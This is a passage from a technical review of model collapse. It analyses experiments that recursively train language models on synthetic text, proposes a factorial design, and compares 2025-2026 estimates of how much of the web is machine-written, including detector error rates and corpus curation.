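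Hodel and West's experiment shows how hard such loops can be to interpret. They divided WikiText-2 passages among up to 16 copies of a model, then pooled the copies' output after each round and redistributed it for the next. With 16 copies, perplexity on real text improved over time even though the training text was all synthetic. They argue that different models correct each other's errors. But each copy had seen only a sixteenth of the real text at the start, so it may also have improved because each round gave it five more passes of training and new text generated from the other copies' real passages. An experiment could test how much of the improvement depends on real prompts by ending them after the first round and having each model continue passages from the latest synthetic corpus instead.

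### Training length and the choice of checkpoint

Longer training can improve an undertrained model but damage one that has already learned its corpus. A model that makes many passes over a small corpus starts to memorize quirks of that sample, such as odd phrases or wrong facts. It then reproduces them, and the next model learns them as ordinary features of the data.

The runs on a fifth of TinyStories suggest that training length matters more under accumulation than under replacement. Increasing the number of passes per generation from one to three barely changed the rise in loss under replacement (from 0.65 to 0.63), but it reduced the fall in loss under accumulation by more than half (from 0.28 to 0.12).

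When each stage continues training from the previous stage's weights, the model's passes over the data accumulate. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues train for ten passes at each of six stages, so the model sees some version of the oldest split up to 60 times. In total, it can process 35 times as much text as the original dataset contains. Overfitting is therefore another possible cause of the decline they observed.

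Researchers often limit overfitting by saving checkpoints of the model during training and keeping the one that best predicts a validation set. Both Shumailov and colleagues and Hodel and West used real text as the validation set. This gives each generation feedback from real text that isn't counted in the stated share of real data. If synthetic text does more harm with each pass, this method will tend to select an early checkpoint and hide some of the harm. Training for a fixed number of steps and reporting the scores after each pass would show that harm.

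### The first model and the first corpus

A poor first model can make recursion look more harmful if researchers report absolute error, or less harmful if they report error relative to the first model. In the regression model of replacement, each generation normally adds an error of c, so the error at generation 10 is 10c, ten times the first model's. If the first model instead has an error of 5c and later generations add the normal amount, the error at generation 10 is 14c, which is higher but only 2.8 times the first model's.

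A weak model can also cause most of the damage in the first synthetic generation. Le trained small models that write one character at a time, and they misspelled most rare words straight away. After six all-synthetic generations, only 4 percent of the original coverage of rare words remained. Much of that loss reflects poor spelling, which would do harm even in a single round. To measure how much repetition adds to the loss, researchers should report the first drop separately from later ones. They can also vary only the first model's training time, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did.

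The initial corpus also affects the results. In the TinyStories experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the data treated as real, in language simple enough for young children. Such a corpus is suitable for comparing designs because a small model can learn it well. It is less suitable for studying how rare human knowledge disappears, because it lacks much of that knowledge from the start. The real-data share in such a loop is the share of text from the GPT models, and a perfect score would mean matching those models rather than human writers.

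Even two human-written corpora can give different results. Le ran the same word-counting model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 tokens per generation. After 12 all-synthetic generations, perplexity had grown by a factor of 7.7 on Darwin and 4.1 on Melville, although both chains had lost about four fifths of their rare words. A single corpus can't show whether the speed of a decline is typical. Running the TinyStories loop on human-written stories of similar length and vocabulary would show how much starting from machine-written text matters.

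### How many chains are enough

Many of these comparisons use only one chain per setting. Generations within a chain aren't independent repetitions, because a chance deviation in the third generation affects all later ones. In Gu and colleagues' continued chain, the score fell from −305 to −2,192 in seven generations, and nobody knows whether a second chain would do the same.

Runs with the same settings and seed don't always give the same result. In Liu and Han's experiments, reruns changed the uniqueness score by up to 0.017, and moving a run to a different computer cluster changed it by up to 0.07. Those differences are small compared with a fall from 0.98 to 0.15, but they would matter in a comparison between 0.90 and 0.95.

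The number of chains needed depends on the size of the effect, but tests that use only the ranking of the results also require a minimum number. With three chains per design, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so even if every chain of one design beats every chain of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with four chains per design and 0.008 with five.

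### A factorial design

A factorial experiment tries every combination of settings, so researchers can estimate the effect of each setting and see whether one changes the effect of another. The following design uses two corpus sizes and three real-data shares to separate the effects of corpus size, real-data share and weight inheritance. The table gives the number of real tokens in each generation's corpus.

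| Corpus size | 10% real | 40% real | 100% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 tokens | 25,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers run each of the six combinations twice, once restarting from the base model and once continuing from the latest weights, which makes 12 settings. With five chains per setting and ten generations per chain, the experiment requires 12 × 5 × 10 = 600 training runs. Sharing a few first models among all 60 chains would save only 50 runs, and the chains would no longer be independent.

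In every chain, the first corpus contains only real text. Each later generation receives new real text, published after the base model's pretraining, in the proportion shown. The latest model generates the rest freely at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off and a separate seed for every text. Every model trains for the same number of steps, and researchers measure its loss on real text and the variety of the text it generates.

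The all-real chains are the control for forgetting. Suppose the final test losses at one corpus size were as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Weights | 100% real | 10% real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Continue | 3.15 | 3.60 | 0.45 |

Continuing adds 0.40 to the loss in the chains with 10 percent real data. It adds 0.15 even when all the text is real, so only 0.25 of the increase comes from the combination of inherited weights and synthetic text.

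Two of the combinations contain 100,000 real tokens, which make up 40 percent of one corpus and 10 percent of the other. Comparing them shows the effect of adding synthetic text to a constant amount of real text. Comparing the two corpus sizes at the same share of real text shows the effect of having more text of both kinds. However, because the number of training steps is fixed, the models make four passes over the small corpus for every pass over the large one, and this difference in repetition could also affect both comparisons.

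Testing two temperatures, two kinds of prompt and two training lengths in every combination would multiply the 600 runs by eight, to 4,800. Changing each of these separately would take far fewer runs if it were done under both weight rules but for only one combination of the other settings, such as the large corpus with 10 percent real data. Each change would add 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 runs, so all three would bring the total to 900.

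These runs are practical with small models. Le ran ten generations of OPT-125m, with about 256,000 tokens each, in roughly three minutes on one consumer graphics card. Even if every chain took four times as long, the basic 60 chains would finish in about 12 hours. The full grid would take far more compute with models of several billion parameters, but researchers could use the small-model results to choose a few settings to repeat at that scale.

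## How closely the designs match the web

Researchers choose how much synthetic text each corpus contains in a simulated loop, but on the web they have to estimate it with detectors, programs that classify text as human- or machine-written from patterns in its wording. Several teams made large-scale estimates in 2025 and 2026. Their results vary from 10 to 50 percent, mostly because they counted different things.

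### New pages and stored pages

Most of these teams sampled Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They sampled domains first and then pages within each domain, taking extra pages from heavily linked domains, which a simple random sample would mostly miss. They reweighted the results to represent every page with at least 500 characters of main text.

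Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took a simple random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. They also looked separately at pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

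Two other teams focused on new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive, so its monthly samples consist of pages that were new to the archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 dated English articles.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted websites whose prose is mostly machine-written. They judged each site from 15 pages, so errors on single pages largely cancel out. In tests, they mislabelled 0.12 percent of human-written sites.

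| Study | What it counts | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stored pages, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Stored pages, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stored pages, English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | mid-2025 | 35% |
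| Graphite | New English articles | early 2026 | 50% |
| He and colleagues | English sites that are mostly machine-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |

Pages containing machine-written text make up a larger share of new pages than of all the pages a crawler finds today, because many of those are old. Their share of everything archives have ever stored is lower still. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. A rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates suggests that only 6 or 7 percent of the pages in all 71 crawls since 2019 combined would contain machine-written text, because 35 of the crawls predate ChatGPT. Removing duplicates would raise that figure, since an old page can appear in dozens of crawls.

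### What detector errors do to the figures

Detectors miss some machine-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones. If a detector flags a fraction q of all pages, catches a fraction s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human ones, the true machine-written share is (q − f)/(s − f). With q = 27 percent, s = 72 percent and f = 4.5 percent, the true share is 33 percent. If s is only 60 percent and q and f are unchanged, it is 41 percent.

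Researchers can measure f by running the detector on pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues' main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that mix English with another language. They had to measure s on collections of text whose origin is known. The detector caught 72 percent of the machine-written English texts in one such collection, but only 36 percent of the non-English ones in another.

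The researchers combined two detectors in a statistical model that estimates the detectors' error rates and the machine-written share together. The model's 95 percent interval for the share in August 2026 is 22.9 to 24.4 percent. This narrow range depends on the assumption that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. When the researchers assumed no change, the estimate was 27.7 percent, but that version fitted the data much worse. When they let the error rates drift gradually, in a pilot with a small part of the data, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. The crawls alone aren't enough to tell whether a rise in flags comes from more machine-written text or more false alarms. False alarms seem unlikely to explain most of the growth, though, because Graphite's three detectors all show a similar steep rise after ChatGPT's release.

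The gap between 10 and 33 percent for stored English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues scored all the text on a page, kept pages with little main text and did not correct for machine-written pages that the detector missed. Their cut-off also seems stricter, because it flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they did not extract the main text, leave out pages with little of it or correct for missed pages. They write that this range brackets the 10 percent, but 10 lies below it, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Visokay and colleagues' choice of pages is more relevant to training, because developers also extract the main text and discard pages that have little of it.

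Both figures include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited, so neither measures the synthetic share as the experiments define it. In one test on documents with a known mixture, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the text. However, Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 30 percent of long pages and 15 percent of short ones, so flagged pages make up a larger share of the web's words than of its pages.

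### The web on the experimental schedules

If we treat every flagged page as synthetic, 76 percent of the August 2026 crawl is real. In experiments that accumulate data in equal batches, the real share falls to 50 percent in the second generation, so by this measure the web has not yet reached the second generation of a typical experiment. The comparison also depends on how many models separate a text from a human writer.

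If human text has a depth of 0, a model trained only on human text produces text of depth 1, and a model trained on a corpus with average depth D produces text of depth 1 + D. Under replacement, the tenth model produces text of depth 10. Under accumulation in equal batches, model t produces text with an average depth of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t, which is 2.9 for the tenth model.

The depth is much lower for the web. In January 2025, about 11 percent of crawled pages contained machine-written text, so text from models trained on that crawl or earlier ones would have a depth of at most about 1.1.

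| Corpus | Real-data share | Average depth of the next model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, generation 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accumulation, generation 10 | 10% | 2.9 |
| Accumulation, generation 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Common Crawl, August 2026 | 76% | about 1.3 |
| All crawls since 2019 | 93% or 94% | about 1.1 |

These figures are rough. Developers also deliberately train on other models' output, which adds depth that can't be measured from a web crawl. Pages that people wrote and a model only polished reduce the depth.

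About 50 to 65 percent of new material on the web is also human-written, a larger share than in the batches of most experiments. In the basic version of Briesch and colleagues' expanding cycle, the share is 10 percent. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation of repeated Gaussian fitting, the error initially rose only if more than about 65 percent of each batch was synthetic. The synthetic share of new web material is below that level, but their model has only random errors, so this is weak reassurance about language models.

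The share of crawled pages that contain machine-written text is growing faster than before. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. If the later rate continued, the share would reach half by late 2029 and 90 percent by about 2034. A 2022 Europol report, which Axios cites, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, but the web is far from that level.

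The machine-written share of stored pages could also level off, approaching 50 percent if half of all new pages remained human-written. Graphite's data offer some support for this, since the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

But a plateau in new articles doesn't fit well with faster growth in stored pages. If pages were replaced at a constant rate, Graphite's figures would imply roughly the same growth in both periods, but growth in the English-only share rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. The most likely explanation seems to be that machine-written text is spreading mainly on pages that aren't articles, such as business websites, since 79 percent of the overall increase came from the least-linked domains, which include many small businesses and local organisations. Owners may also be rewriting old pages, or detector errors may have changed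 over time.

### Conditions for a realistic experiment

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, list five trends that a realistic study should reproduce:

- Developers use more computing power for each new model.
- They train on more data.
- The quality of that data improves.
- Synthetic data accumulates alongside old and new real data.
- The real-data share falls.

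Between the first and third versions of Meta's Llama models, the number of processors used for training rose from about 2,000 to 16,000, and the training data grew from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues reject designs that replace all earlier data with model output, because developers don't delete the internet after training a model and don't have to train the next one only on its predecessor's output. They also wrote in 2025 that they knew of no leading model whose developer had started from its predecessor's weights. This counts against experiments that carry weights from one model to the next, at least as simulations of training from scratch on web text.

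No loop described so far meets all five conditions. Accumulation comes closest, but the model in these experiments stays the same size in every generation. On the web, later synthetic text comes from larger and better models. An experiment with a fixed model could overstate the damage, because the model keeps repeating errors that a better one might stop making.

Critics can reply that training sets lose real data even without a mass deletion of the web. A developer who trains only on the latest crawl misses pages that their owners have since removed, and gets three or four times the synthetic share of someone who pools every crawl since 2019. Filters can also remove old text. He and colleagues applied the quality filter from Dolma, an open collection of training text, to pages from 2014 and from 2020 to 2026. Among English pages that were long enough, it rejected 21 percent of the old ones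 and 15 percent of the recent ones. Changes in page layout could explain the difference, and losing a fifth of old pages is very far from replacing them all. Still, a filter that favours recent text slightly lowers the share of real data.

Training budgets are also finite. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of about one quadrillion tokens of available text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 percent of that, so even the largest corpora contain only a small part of the available text. Fixed-budget subsampling imitates this limit by choosing text at random, but a developer can deliberately keep the same old human text in every corpus. A limited budget does more harm if developers prefer recent pages, which they need for recent facts. The corpus then resembles Briesch and colleagues' incremental cycle, in which new text replaces old text and variety falls quickly.

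The most serious objection concerns rare content, and Schaeffer and colleagues largely accept it. They expect that average loss won't rise catastrophically or without limit, but that models will lose some rare data. They can't say how much or how fast. Losing rare data would barely change the average loss. If rare material makes up 1 percent of the test text and the loss on it rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.01.

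They also calculate how long total collapse would take if each generation sampled a new corpus from the word frequencies of the last. With a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. But words that occur only once would start vanishing in the first generation, however large the corpus is.

There is some evidence that content on the web is narrowing. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar pages are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Machine-written pages averaged 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for human-written pages, although both groups were still very varied. Similarity was also higher in months with more machine-written text (a correlation of 0.47), but this is weak evidence of cause and effect because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 could produce the same correlation. The study found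 no significant link between machine-written text and factual errors or uniform style, and it did not test whether rare subjects are disappearing.

### More than one family of models

Most recursive experiments follow a single lineage, in which each model trains on output from its own predecessors. Text on the web comes from many models, and Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether the damage persists in such a mixture.

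A simple calculation suggests that a mixture of models helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose k models contribute equally to a shared pool, and each has a random error with an expected square of 1. If the correlation between any two models' errors is r, the expected squared error of the pool's average is r + (1 − r)/k. With ten models, this is 0.1 if their errors are independent and 0.55 if r is 0.5. Adding more models can't bring it below r, and it doesn't reduce a bias that every model shares. Developers train on overlapping copies of the web, and all the models that learn from a shared pool inherit its errors, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent.

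Hodel and West's pool of up to 16 copies of one model comes closest to this calculation. But the copies started with different parts of the real text, so the improvement with 16 copies may come from shared real information rather than from errors averaging out. Researchers would have to give every copy the same real text to separate the two effects.

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Generated Outputs?* (2025) describes how models can learn concepts from one another that were missing from their own training data, but also become more alike on the tasks they share. In an experiment that scores each model separately, the first effect could look like an improvement while the group becomes less varied.

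*LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) simulates the web as a shared database. Several language models retrieve text from it and generate new text, and the researchers track how the models' outputs converge. The models use the retrieved text as context and are not retrained on it. The design therefore takes little enough compute to study networks of models, and it matches chatbots that search the web more closely than it matches training. Convergence in such a system shows that models can become more alike through the text they retrieve, even if their weights never change.

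A few companies' models probably write most of the synthetic text on the web, an important feature that these designs still leave out. Counting the models would therefore overstate the variety of the text. If one model wrote 70 percent of it and three others wrote 10 percent each, and their errors were independent with equal variance, the variance of the average error, weighted by share, would be 0.52 times that of a single model, compared with 0.25 times for four equal contributors.

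### What curation changes

A training corpus can have a different share of real data than the web does, because developers choose what to keep. Most simulated loops, however, add every generated text to the next corpus without filtering.

Ordinary quality filters do little to remove synthetic text, because they select for fluent, well-formed prose, which language models produce easily. He et al. counted sites only after applying the Dolma filter, and a fifth of the remaining sites were still mostly machine-written. That figure is a minimum, since the detector often misses text from the newest models.

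*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), by Drayson and colleagues, tests a more targeted method. They simulate a corpus that mixes human and machine-written texts without labels. A detector estimates how likely each text is to be machine-written, and they resample the corpus so that texts that look human appear more often. With GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, resampling prevented collapse, and improved performance if the corpus contained enough human text. Because the method has no strict cut-off, a human text that the detector misjudges can still stay in.

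On the web, the benefit of filtering would depend on the detector's errors. If a developer removed every page that Open Pangram flags, and the error rates from Visokay and colleagues' tests held, the machine-written share of English-only pages would fall from 33 to about 12 or 13 percent. Among pages without English, the machine-written share would fall only from 17 to about 12 percent, even if the detector flagged just 1 percent of the human-written ones. The filter would also remove more than a quarter of human-written pages that mix English with another language.

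*SynthSentry* scores batches of documents instead of single pages, based on how varied their vocabulary is, how many rare phrases they contain and how much several small language models disagree about them. With a simple threshold, it flagged clean text four times as often as intended. The researchers had to recalibrate it for each kind of text because legal, clinical and code documents are naturally repetitive. In their small fine-tuning test, contamination did not lower accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helps. The test did show a risk in removing more text than was synthetic.

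Developers can also choose sources with less machine-written text. In August 2026, about 6 percent of pages on .edu and .gov domains contained such text, compared with 30 percent on .com. The share was 12 percent on the most heavily linked domains and 28 percent on the least-linked. But the least-linked domains include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and an Elks Lodge in Florida. A developer would look to their pages for the local and unusual details that large sites leave out. Excluding these domains would raise a corpus's share of real data but remove some of the rare human text that is most at risk. If developers excluded them for every new model, the loss would recur at each generation, and a simulation that keeps or samples all text equally would not reproduce it.
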